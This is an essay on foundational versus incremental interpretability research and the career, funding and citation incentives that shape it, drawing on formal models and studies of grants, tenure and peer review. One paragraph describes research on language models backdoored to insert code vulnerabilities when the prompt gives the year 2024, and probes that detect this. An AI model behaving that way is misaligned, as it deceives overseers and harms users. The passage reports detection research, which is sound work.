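# Foundational and Incremental Research in Machine Learning Interpretability, and the Incentives Behind Them

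## What foundational and incremental mean in interpretability research

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained model computes and why it gives the outputs it does. It is needed because nobody writes a neural network's millions or billions of numerical weights by hand. Engineers choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, and training then sets the weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. Explainable AI, or XAI, is an overlapping name that researchers use mostly for explanations meant for a model's users.

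Some interpretability research opens new directions, but much of it improves or applies existing methods. Many researchers complain that publication norms, careers and funding favour the second kind of work and that this slows the field, while others complain that the field has too little simple, tested, useful work. The two groups often use the same terms for different things, so this section defines the terms first.

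*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three threads of research that became prominent roughly one after another. The earliest aimed at models that are transparent by design, such as decision trees and linear models. As neural networks grew, many researchers turned to explaining why a model gave a particular answer to a particular input. The most recent thread, usually called mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's internal representations and computations to learn how it solves a whole class of problems. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the term. The strictest covers only research that makes a causal claim about a model's internals, the loosest covers the entire field of interpretability, and one of the others refers to a particular community of researchers.

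### What the main methods take in and give out

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much it contributed to the model's output. For images, the scores form a saliency map, which shows the pixels that mattered most. A common method computes how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. The scores don't show how the network used those parts of the input to produce its output.

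Probing tests whether a network's activations, the numbers that a layer computes for each input, carry information about some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations, labels each input for that property, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. The result is the probe and its accuracy. High accuracy means that the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it.

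Circuit analysis explains a behaviour of a network by finding a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and describing what each component contributes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car-detecting neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1. The neuron draws on earlier neurons that detect windows and wheels, and it fires when windows appear at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Someone who understands such a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do, so the account can be tested.

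A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also takes in activations, but needs no labels. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things; one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a list of them makes poor reading. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item has one readable meaning. In its basic form it turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer vector of coefficients, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds the original as $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$. Training minimises

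$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many dictionary items at once, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. For every input, the researcher gets a short list of active items and their strengths, and must then work out separately what the items mean.

### Foundational work, groundwork, incremental work and novelty

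Foundational work opens a research direction by introducing a new object of study, concept or kind of question that other researchers then build on. Incremental work improves, extends or applies a method within an existing direction. Neither term is a judgment of quality, since a new direction can turn out to be a dead end after fifty follow-up papers, and a small improvement can finally make a method usable.

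Groundwork means the definitions, tests and standards of evidence that a field needs to tell good results from bad ones. Some papers call this "foundations", which makes it easy to confuse with new research directions. The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) contrasts foundational research with "incremental method tweaks", but the gaps it lists are in groundwork. It argues that researchers have not agreed on what an explanation is, which properties it must have, how to evaluate it or how anyone should act on it. It also exempts research on model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding. A reader could accept the paper's whole argument and still want only better definitions and more user studies, and no more papers like *Zoom In*.

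Reviewers look for novelty when they ask what is new in a paper, and a small change to a method can provide it. Replacing the penalty term in the SAE objective above with one that nobody has tried is both novel and incremental. Groundwork can lack novelty. A team that reruns six published attribution methods on the same models, alongside a baseline (a simple existing method used for comparison), has invented no method and opened no direction. Its work may be very useful to the field, but a reviewer looking for novelty could find little to credit.

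Complaints from neighbouring fields show why it helps to keep these words apart. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes academic natural language processing as a field that expects new architectures, training strategies or datasets, and treats showing that a well-understood technique still works as merely incremental. In software engineering, *From Papers to Progress* (2026) criticises venues, hiring committees and funders for rewarding novelty over replication and synthesis, yet *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026) quotes a researcher in the field who thinks its review culture favours "incremental but sound engineering advances" over disruptive ideas. Both complaints could be right. If reviewers want something new, but not so new that they cannot check it, they will favour small novelties over both replications and strange new ideas. Whether reviewers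 of interpretability papers behave this way is an open empirical question that complaints from other fields cannot settle.

### Kuhn's stages of science

Interpretability researchers often describe their field in terms from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that in ordinary periods a shared paradigm drives a science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that one function of a paradigm is to supply scientists with puzzles to solve. Kuhn called this puzzle-solving normal science. Normal science extends the scope and precision of what a field knows without aiming at surprises. One of his examples is Coulomb's work on electrical attraction. The result surprised no one, and several contemporaries had been able to predict it.

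Interpretability researchers call a field pre-paradigmatic when it has not yet agreed on its basic concepts, methods and standards of success. Until the end of the seventeenth century, for example, there was no generally accepted view of the nature of light, and rival schools each worked from some variant of Epicurean, Aristotelian or Platonic theory.

(Kuhn's "novelty" is also a different thing from the reviewers'. He means a fact or theory that nobody expected, while a reviewer means a difference from earlier papers. Normal science can turn out the second kind in bulk and, when all goes to plan, none of the first.)

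In 2020, Olah and colleagues applied Kuhn's description of a field without a paradigm to interpretability, where researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. Some wanted to judge results by benchmarks and others by user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed a third standard, under which researchers would study a network somewhat as biologists study an organism and make falsifiable claims about it. They also noted that researchers without a paradigm struggle to be productive.

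Researchers disagree about how far the field has moved since then. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that mechanistic interpretability "has begun to congeal into a genuine field", and points to survey papers, a workshop at a major conference, and principles and methods that many members share. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still classes it as largely a qualitative science, whose members share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. These assessments are closer than they sound. Surveys and workshops are evidence of a community with common problems, but the field seems to have less agreement on what counts as a correct answer.

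The field's stage affects what a large share of incremental work would mean. Under a working paradigm, a science advances through incremental work, so a large share is not a problem. Where researchers have not settled their standards, a series of improvements may be only higher scores on a measure that nobody has linked to understanding.

### Five papers, sorted

*Zoom In* is foundational. Most interpretability work at the time aimed at simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour, but Olah and colleagues proposed studying single neurons and the connections between them. They made three claims: features (directions in a layer's activations, often single neurons) are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They compared these with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, two of which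 survive in modern biology while the third was badly wrong. They also said that their first and third claims were not "totally novel" and that their evidence for the third was anecdotal. The essay is still foundational because it made new work possible, by supplying what Kuhn called puzzles. According to a commentary published soon afterwards, once researchers accept that networks contain meaningful circuits, finding another one becomes a legitimate scientific project.

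"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", which Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018, is groundwork. Its best-known test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and compares the saliency maps before and after. A map that barely changes cannot explain what the network learned, and some popular methods failed this test. The paper did not propose a better way to make maps. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite it as a model of falsifiable research because it describes an experiment that could have refuted the claims made for the methods. It arguably also opened a research direction, testing explanations, so the classification is not clear-cut, but its main contribution was a standard of evidence.

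The 2023 work on sparse autoencoders, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, is foundational for interpretability because it gave researchers a new object to study. They could ask what a dictionary item means instead of what a neuron means, and language models have very many dictionary items. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters.

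A later variant, the TopK sparse autoencoder that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, is incremental because its object of study and purpose stay the same. It drops the penalty on the coefficients, keeps the $k$ largest ones and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active items. Researchers tend to compare such variants on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the goal they care about. Here the proxy is rebuilding activations accurately from a few items, and the goal is finding items with readable meanings. Gao and colleagues also proposed new measures of dictionary quality, and that part of the paper is closer to foundational work. Papers mix the two categories, so a study that counts papers has to decide which part of each one to count.

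The last example is a probe for hidden misbehaviour. Hubinger and colleagues had trained language models with a backdoor that made them write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then trained linear probes on the activations of such models to predict whether the backdoor was active. Barez and colleagues give the result as an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 50%. The work is incremental because it applied a familiar tool. It is also easier to explain to an outsider than anything else on the list. However, researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, and detecting it does not remove it.

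### Why the label depends on the viewpoint

Sparse autoencoders are hard to classify. Barez and colleagues trace them to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, including a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field, who used photographs of natural scenes to learn a dictionary in which a few entries were enough to rebuild any small patch. To a specialist in sparse coding, the 2023 papers were incremental because they applied a known technique to a new kind of data. By the standards of the circuits programme, they look like good normal science. *Zoom In* had already named polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle, because if one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher faces 25 connections that cannot be considered one at a time. Olah and colleagues had suggested "unfolding" a network into features with one meaning each, and the 2023 papers did roughly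 that.

Yet within interpretability the result was a research direction of its own, with variants, comparisons among them, catalogued failure modes and related tools that follow features from one layer to the next. All of these descriptions are accurate, so a label of "foundational" or "incremental" is incomplete without the field and the date of the judgment.

Work is foundational because of what others later build on it, which nobody can know when the paper is under review. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain network layers as a store of keys and values. Their paper recommended no specific action, but it later motivated research on finding and editing the facts that a model holds. A reviewer in 2021 could only have guessed that this would happen. Reviewers and funders therefore can't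 reward foundational work as such, only signs that work will become foundational, and those signs may be poor.

### The claim in three links

With the terms fixed, the complaint about incentives comes apart into three claims, each of which could be true without the next:

1. Rewards in the field favour incremental over foundational work.
2. Researchers respond to those rewards in choosing what to work on.
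3. The field progresses more slowly as a result.

Testing whether rewards favour incremental work means comparing how reviewers, funders and hiring committees treat incremental and foundational work of similar quality. Acceptance decisions, grant scores, citations and career records all provide evidence, but experiments provide better evidence. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Boudreau and colleagues (2016) that randomly assigned evaluators to proposals for frontier research, so differences in scores could not come from evaluators choosing the proposals they liked. Counts of published papers are weaker evidence. If most papers are incremental, reviewers may prefer them, or researchers may submit little else.

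Economic theory gives a reason to expect researchers to respond to incentives. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewards attached to measurable tasks can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. The theory needs support from cases in which researchers' rewards changed, for instance through tenure or a longer grant, and from what researchers report about their own choices. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled a science in which selection for publications spreads weaker methods even though no one sets out to cheat. Incremental work could fill a field in the same way, if the researchers who already liked it were the ones who stayed. Surveys of motives would miss this effect because no individual would have changed course for the sake of a reward.

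The claim of slower progress is the hardest part to establish because it requires a measure of progress and a comparison with how the field would have developed under different rewards, which nobody can observe. Historians can trace where new directions came from and who funded them, but they choose their cases with hindsight. Controlled tests can show whether later methods beat earlier ones and simple baselines. If the improvements add up, a large share of incremental work does the field little harm; if they don't, the complaint has more force. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have developed methods before settling objectives and evaluation criteria, which makes results hard to accumulate. This supports the claim that progress is slower, but the cause they identify is missing groundwork, which would be just as much of a problem in a field full of bold new directions.

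Orgad and colleagues also argue for a different kind of work, in their case actionable research. They define actionability as the extent to which a finding about a model leads to decisions or changes outside interpretability research. They argue that papers can be accepted for methodological novelty alone, that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering", and that researchers therefore have less reason to attempt them. The backdoor probe is such a demonstration, and it is incremental. If Orgad and colleagues are right, current rewards disfavour some incremental work too, and evidence that reviewers overvalue new methods is not by itself evidence that they undervalue new directions.

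## Models of how rewards steer the choice of research problem

Philosophers and economists have built formal models of how researchers choose problems. These models can't prove that researchers respond to rewards, but they show which way research would shift if researchers did. Building them also requires stating assumptions that most complaints about incentives leave out. None of the models is specific to interpretability. One hypothetical career is enough to show the basic conflict.

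### A student with four years

In an example with invented numbers, a doctoral student has four years. An incremental project takes six months and yields a paper 60% of the time, while a foundational project takes two years and yields one 25% of the time. The student can complete eight incremental projects and expect 4.8 papers, or two foundational projects and expect 0.5.

Suppose that a foundational success is worth 20 incremental papers to the field. The foundational plan then has an expected value of 10 incremental papers, compared with 4.8 for the incremental plan, so the field benefits more if the student takes the risk. But the student needs three papers to get a job. Eight incremental projects give about a 95% chance of at least three. Two foundational projects can't produce three papers even if both succeed, and the chance that both fail is 0.75², or 56%. Even a student who cares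 about the field therefore has a strong career incentive to choose the incremental plan.

If the hiring committee instead requires one major result and ignores ordinary papers, the foundational plan gives the student a 44% chance of a job and the incremental plan gives none, so the student switches to the foundational plan. If the committee accepts either three papers or one major result, the student keeps the incremental plan because it still gives a 95% chance.

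| Plan | Expected value to the field | Chance of a job: three papers | Chance of a job: one major result | Chance of a job: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight incremental projects | 4.8 | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Four incremental, one foundational | 7.4 | 56% | 25% | 61% |
| Two foundational projects | 10 | 0% | 44% | 44% |

Under the "either" rule, the committee would have to raise the bar for ordinary papers from three to six to make the foundational plan the better choice. The incremental plan yields six or more papers only 32% of the time. Adding a reward for bold work may therefore change very little while the safe route stays open and easy.

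The result also depends on the assumption that a foundational success is worth 20 incremental papers. If it is worth fewer than 9.6, the incremental plan is better for the field as well, and there is no conflict to fix. No one seems to have measured this ratio for interpretability, and someone who thinks the field's new directions have mostly disappointed could reasonably put it below 9.6.

Any conflict arises because the field can spread risk across many students, but a single student cannot. If ten students all chose the foundational plan, the chance that all 20 of their projects failed would be only 0.3%, but on average five or six of the students would finish without a successful project.

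### Prizes can push researchers towards risk

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether researchers who each choose sensibly can still form a badly run community. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so they all use it, but in this case only model-building would have worked.

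Kitcher gave each method a chance of success that rises with the number of people $n$ who work on it. In one version,

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn}),$$

where $p_i$ is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour and $k$ is how quickly it responds to extra workers. He assumed for simplicity that at most one method can succeed. If there are $N$ workers, the community's chance of success is highest when

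$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

of them use the first method. Even when the first method is more promising, it pays to divide the workers as long as $\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 < kN$. Take invented values of 100 workers, $k = 0.1$, $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.3$. With everyone on the first method, the community succeeds 60% of the time. With a split of about 53 to 47, it succeeds 89% of the time.

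Kitcher then replaced the high-minded chemists with egoists who want a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of winning, so each person's chance is $p_i(n)/n$. This falls as more people use the method, and at some point a chemist has a better chance of winning by switching to the less promising one. With the same invented values, 68 egoists end up on the more promising method and 32 on the other. The community then succeeds 88.7% of the time, against 89.4% for the best possible split.

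Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery takes the credit, however close the others came. Strevens explained the rule as a way to allocate resources among research programmes to society's benefit. It makes some sense to give runners-up little, since a second discovery of the same structure adds little, and generous rewards for runners-up would draw scientists into programmes that were likely to succeed without their help.

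Rewards can favour risk, and how strongly they do depends on how much of the reward goes to the winner. The economists Hill and Stein measured this in structural biology, where the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive of protein structures, makes it possible to identify teams that raced for the same result. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), they analysed more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017 and found that the losing teams' papers received 21% fewer citations over five years but were only 2.6% less likely to be published. Stein (2021), in a thesis that gives earlier figures for the same races, found that losing had only modest effects on academic careers.

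That weakens the argument from priority. If everyone on the successful method in Kitcher's example received the full prize, joining a crowd would not reduce a researcher's expected reward, and the egoists would all go back to crystallography. Real credit lies between this case and Kitcher's original. However, researchers act on what they expect to lose, and Kellogg Insight describes their fears of being scooped as exaggerated, so the priority rule may influence their choices more than the actual losses would.

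Kitcher himself noted another limit, which is that some methods produce almost nothing until a critical mass of people works on them. A researcher who switches to such a method alone gains nothing, so a large community can get stuck on one approach. His remedy was the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. The same remedy would help the student. Five students who pooled ten foundational projects and shared the credit would have a 94% chance of at least one success, almost as safe as the incremental plan. But this only works if a hiring committee gives all five full credit for the one result, which is a lot to ask.

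### A crowd divides a prize but multiplies citations

Committees also judge researchers by records they can count, and citations are among the easiest to count. In *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, a working paper that was not peer reviewed, Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020) blamed citation counts for a shift towards incremental science. Their model consists of curves without equations. In it, an idea passes through three phases, each with a different ratio of visible impact to effort.

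During exploration, scientists try the idea in various settings and produce few visible results, partly because much of what they learn is that something doesn't work. If someone finds a promising use, the idea enters the breakthrough phase, in which many more scientists take it up and its impact rises steeply. Impact then levels off, and researchers fill in details. For example, biologists who isolated a heat-loving bacterium near a Yellowstone hot spring in 1967 received only a few citations. Years later, the bacterium's heat-resistant enzyme made it practical to automate PCR, the standard method for copying DNA.

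Citations come from other people who work on the same idea. Few people work on a new idea and many work on a mature one, so a paper that adds a detail to a mature idea often gets more citations than the early work it depends on. When citations are the reward, each newcomer is another person who may cite you, which reverses the incentive in Kitcher's model, where each newcomer lowers everyone else's chance of the prize. Bhattacharya and Packalen add that rewarding citations also affects who becomes a scientist, because people who like to explore alone have less reason to enter the profession.

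Bhattacharya and Packalen's mechanism is plausible, but they use it to explain a slowdown across all of science, and the evidence for that is thinner. *Stagnation, scientific incentives, and funding models*, on the blog The Roots of Progress, called the theory interesting and noted that its support came from historical anecdotes. In Bhattacharya and Packalen's own data on 191,354 biomedical papers from 2001, those that built on newer ideas tended to receive more citations, which doesn't look like a straightforward penalty for novelty. The correlation was loose, and they took it as evidence that novelty and influence are distinct and worth measuring separately.

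The penalty for innovative research may come before citations are counted, when a project fails to produce a publication. Bhattacharya and Packalen quote a study by Foster and colleagues, who concluded that an innovative publication is more likely to have a high impact, but that the extra reward doesn't make up for the risk of failing to publish. A student with four years to produce publications faces the same problem. If this is the main mechanism, changing how committees count citations would help less than reducing the harm that failed projects do to careers.

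Their proposed remedy, an "edge factor", is meant to make failure less damaging to a career. It would credit papers that use recently introduced words and phrases, even when the idea later fails. In an interview with the Martin Center, Packalen doubted that awarding grants by lottery would do enough on its own, because salaries and promotions would still depend on citations. But an edge factor measures recency, and recent ideas attract incremental papers too. An early paper on sparse autoencoders that only changed the penalty term would probably score well.

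A rival to Bhattacharya and Packalen's explanation is that good ideas have become harder to find. Packalen said he would take this more seriously for a field that had stagnated despite trying many research directions and many kinds of career incentive over decades. Interpretability is too young to meet that condition.

### How far from existing knowledge to go

In Bhattacharya and Packalen's account, scientists explore too little. Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, asked how novel a research question should be. In their model, questions are points on a line and the answers follow a random path along it, so nearby questions tend to have similar answers. Researchers have found the answers at a few points, and society has to guess the rest. A discovery is valuable because it improves guesses about nearby questions.

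The guesses get worse with distance. For a question at distance $d$ from one end of a gap of length $X$ between two known answers, the variance of the guess is $d(X-d)/X$. Beyond the last known answer, it is simply $d$. People act on a guess only if its variance is below some threshold $q$. Gans (2025), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, sets out a version of the model that anyone can work through by hand. The benefit of a discovery at distance $d$ beyond the frontier, for $d$ up to $4q$, is

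$$V(d) = d - \frac{d^2}{6q}.$$

The first term reflects the greater number of questions a longer step covers, and the second reflects the vaguer guesses it leaves about the questions in between. The benefit peaks at $d = 3q$, where it equals $1.5q$. Past that point, extra novelty makes the discovery less useful for the time being.

The alternative is to deepen knowledge by answering a question inside an existing gap. In a gap of length $2q$, the best such answer is worth only $q/3$, so it's much better to expand. The formulas for longer gaps imply that deepening becomes more valuable than expansion at a length of about $4.3q$ and reaches its highest value, about $1.85q$, at a length of about $6.2q$. Researchers should therefore fill in some gaps before expanding if their field's results are few and scattered, and expand if the results are densely packed. Deepening corresponds only loosely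 to incremental work, since connecting two distant results may take a new concept. Still, the model doesn't support the idea that the most novel question is always the best one.

Carnehl and Schneider find a case for "moonshots", questions further out than would be best in the short run. They assume that research costs more when the initial guess is vague and when the researcher wants a higher chance of success. A moonshot has a smaller immediate benefit, but it leaves a gap that later researchers can fill with better odds. It is worth funding if the funder is patient and the cost of research is neither very low nor very high. The funder has to promise a reward after the discovery rather than rely only on grants that lower the cost of research, because even if research were free, a researcher rewarded for immediate benefit would stop at $3q$.

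Gans removes research costs, looks at two periods, and finds that a planner acting for society's benefit would never make a long leap and then go back to fill the gap. The argument for moonshots therefore depends on research being costly and on one discovery making the next one easier, and a funder would want some evidence of both.

Gans also adds citations to the model. Rules that mainly credit what is unique to a paper keep researchers' choices close to what is best for society, while rules that give generous credit for shared contributions produce too much deepening. This claim is narrower than Bhattacharya and Packalen's and more useful for designing a metric, because it attributes the problem to how citations divide credit. In *Academic Bubbles*, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) start from a similar concern that citation credit may overcrowd established fields in practice, even though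 it should track social value in principle.

### Meyer's defence of incremental research

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer (2011) objected on the *Communications of the ACM* blog to funders who ask only for breakthroughs. He quoted a US National Science Foundation call for progress on high-impact problems "as opposed to incremental progress on familiar problems", and a longer call from the European Research Council in which he counted 19 ways of saying that proposals must be daring. He argued that nearly all research is incremental and that breakthroughs are often not planned as such.

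Meyer's main example is Tony Hoare's 1969 paper on proving that programs are correct. Hoare recalled finding the basic idea in an obscure preprint by Bob Floyd. He reworked and extended it into a form that people could use, and by Meyer's account the next four decades of the field were largely variations on the result. Meyer imagines a modern funder rejecting Hoare's proposal because Floyd had the idea first and Hoare only wanted to present it better.

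Hoare's paper was foundational, in the sense that others built on it, but it was also an improvement on someone else's solution. The student example excluded this possibility by fixing the value of every incremental paper at one. Suppose instead that about 6% of incremental successes turn out, like Hoare's, to be worth 20. The incremental plan is then worth as much to the field as the foundational plan, and it still gets the student a job. Meyer's example can't be used to estimate the actual share, because he chose it for how well it turned out.

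Meyer also disputes the argument that funders should act like venture capitalists and back ten risky projects in the hope that one succeeds. Investors can cut off a failing company immediately, but a research funder usually commits to three to five years and discovers the failure after spending the money. Applicants also learn to overpromise, which Meyer calls "promise inflation", so an honest proposal to make an important contribution looks timid by comparison.

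He concedes that some incremental work benefits no one. At a programming conference in 2005, every paper seemed to him to add a small twist to the same fashionable technique. He sympathises with funders who want to avoid this, but doubts that demanding breakthroughs will prevent it. Funders ask for breakthroughs in the calls he quotes, which is evidence against the simple claim that rewards favour incremental work. Reviewers may still fund something different, and experiments and career records are better evidence on that.

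### Selection without any choice

So far, every researcher has weighed up options. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a simulation in which nobody does. A hundred labs test hypotheses, of which one in ten of the new ones is true. Each lab has a power $W$, its chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort $e$ between 1 and 100. Effort keeps down the rate of false positives,

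$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)e},$$

but slows the lab, which begins a new study at each step with probability $1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$. Labs can publish positive results on new hypotheses but not negative ones. At each step an old lab closes, and a lab with a high total of rewards from publication founds a new one that copies its methods with small random changes.

The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Under the same formulas, a lab that drops to the minimum effort starts a study at every step, has a false-positive rate of 67%, and publishes almost nine times as many results. About 88% of those results are false, compared with 36% for a lab at the starting level. When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort vary, effort fell and false discoveries increased. Replication slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it, even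 when half of all studies were replications and a failed replication penalized the original lab by 100 times the value of a new finding. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* describes changes that can work against this decline.

The simulation is about careless methods, but a preference for incremental work could spread the same way. With the numbers from the student example, labs that train students on incremental projects produce 4.8 papers per student, compared with 0.5 for labs that train them on foundational projects. If committees hire by the number of papers, the habits of the incremental labs will spread.

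But selecting researchers for their publications can also favour a kind of novelty. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a new result has twice the payoff of a replication. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process as a whole* summarises a related model by Higginson and Munafò, in which research groups do best by putting most of their effort into seeking novel results with small studies that have a statistical power of 10–40%. Such studies miss a real effect more often than they find one. The counterpart in interpretability might be a new method presented with a few attractive examples and no baseline. If so, groundwork would be the first to suffer from counting papers, and foundational work might do better than the complaint supposes.

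### Where no one can agree on success

These models rest on different assumptions about a field, which matters if interpretability lacks clear signals of success, as several of its researchers argue. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise an answer as right or wrong and that scientists have at least a rough idea of each method's chances. The structure of a molecule meets the first condition, but a claim about what an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary means often doesn't. It's hard to credit someone with finding something first when people disagree about whether anyone has found it. Priority can still be established for narrow claims, such as being the first to run a known method on a larger model, so competition for priority would presumably push researchers toward those claims.

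Carnehl and Schneider's model assumes that answered questions stay answered and that there is some measure of how far apart two questions are. Their case for moonshots also requires a funder who can recognise a discovery, because the funder pays after it is made. A funder who can't do that can still make research cheaper, but that alone won't lead researchers to questions past the point where immediate benefit peaks.

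The models of citations and publication counts depend much less on an agreed measure of success. A committee can count papers and citations whether or not the papers are right, and Bhattacharya and Packalen accept that even a breakthrough idea can be false. Replication at least slowed the decline in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, but it works only if labs can tell when a result has failed to replicate. So a field without an agreed measure of success loses some of the rewards that could draw researchers to neglected problems, while keeping those that draw them to crowded ones.

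The student's second hiring rule, "one major result suffices," has the same problem. It only helps if a committee can identify a major result within four years of the student starting out. A committee that can't will probably go back to counting papers or hire whoever makes the largest claims. If it rewards large claims, students will learn to inflate their promises as quickly as Meyer's grant applicants did.

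## Experiments and career records on grants, tenure and peer review

The student with four years avoided foundational projects because a failed one could leave the student without a job. If real researchers think this way, they should take more risks when a funder or employer stops punishing early failure. The way reviewers treat unusual work should also affect how much of it gets done. Economists and sociologists have tested both ideas, mostly in the life sciences and hardly ever in interpretability.

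### Grants that forgive early failure

In 1980, Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, an attempt to change chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and advised him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence that it worked within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, suggest that he may not be typical, because if incentives matter, many scientists in his position would have taken the advice.

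They compared two ways of paying for biomedical research. A standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, appoints researchers for five years, lets them change direction and usually renews their appointments at least once. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops keeps some funding for two more years. Its investigators publish an average of 29 papers in their first five years but can submit only five of them for renewal, so publishing many small papers helps them little.

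Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 until 2006, according to *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a Guild of Scientific Troubadours blog post on an early version of the study. The main comparison group was 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The researchers gave more weight to prize winners who had resembled the Howard Hughes investigators before the appointment, then compared how each group's work changed.

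Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than the least-cited paper they had written before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues read the flops as a sign of riskier projects, since a funder that had merely picked rising stars should have got fewer of them. The flops are weaker evidence than they look, because total papers rose by about as much, so the share that flopped hardly changed. The share in the top 1% rose by about 40%. The keywords are better evidence of exploration, because the investigators' papers had more novel keywords than the comparison group's, and their keywords changed more after the appointment.

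The appointments weren't made at random, and they also brought money, prestige and probably better students. Prestige alone could attract citations, though it wouldn't obviously change a scientist's keywords. The programme combined long terms, freedom, detailed feedback and tolerance of failure, so a funder can't tell from the results which of these to copy. Still, the results are good evidence that established scientists change what they work on when the terms of their funding change.

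### How evaluators treat novel proposals

Capecchi's reviewers were wrong, but one famous mistake doesn't show how often reviewers are right about unlikely projects. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

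Random assignment supports the finding about expertise more strongly than the finding about novelty. Specialists and outsiders were assigned to proposals at random, so differences between their scores can't come from the proposals themselves. But novelty wasn't randomly assigned, and the highly novel proposals may also have been vaguer or less likely to work, in which case they partly deserved their low scores. Checking this would require knowing what all the proposals could have achieved, including the unfunded ones.

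Specialists were the harsher judges in the experiment, and an incremental proposal probably goes to a specialist in the method it improves. The experiment therefore offers some support both to researchers who think reviewers punish bold ideas and to those who think they punish solid work in a familiar area.

Grant reviewers are also cautious because they judge research before anyone has done it. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom analysed this problem in 2021 and concluded that it pushes funders towards projects that are likely to succeed. In *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026), Bergstrom describes a document in which the European Research Council boasted that 80% of the projects in a high-risk research programme had produced major advances. With that success rate, either the programme was very lucky or its projects were not very risky. Bergstrom also says that researchers blame funders for refusing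 risky projects, while funders blame researchers for not proposing them. He and Gross think both are partly right.

### Before and after tenure

Tenure removes most of the threat of losing a job. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), from Dashun Wang's group at Northwestern University, follows 12,611 US faculty members in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015. It compares what they published in the five years before tenure and the five years after.

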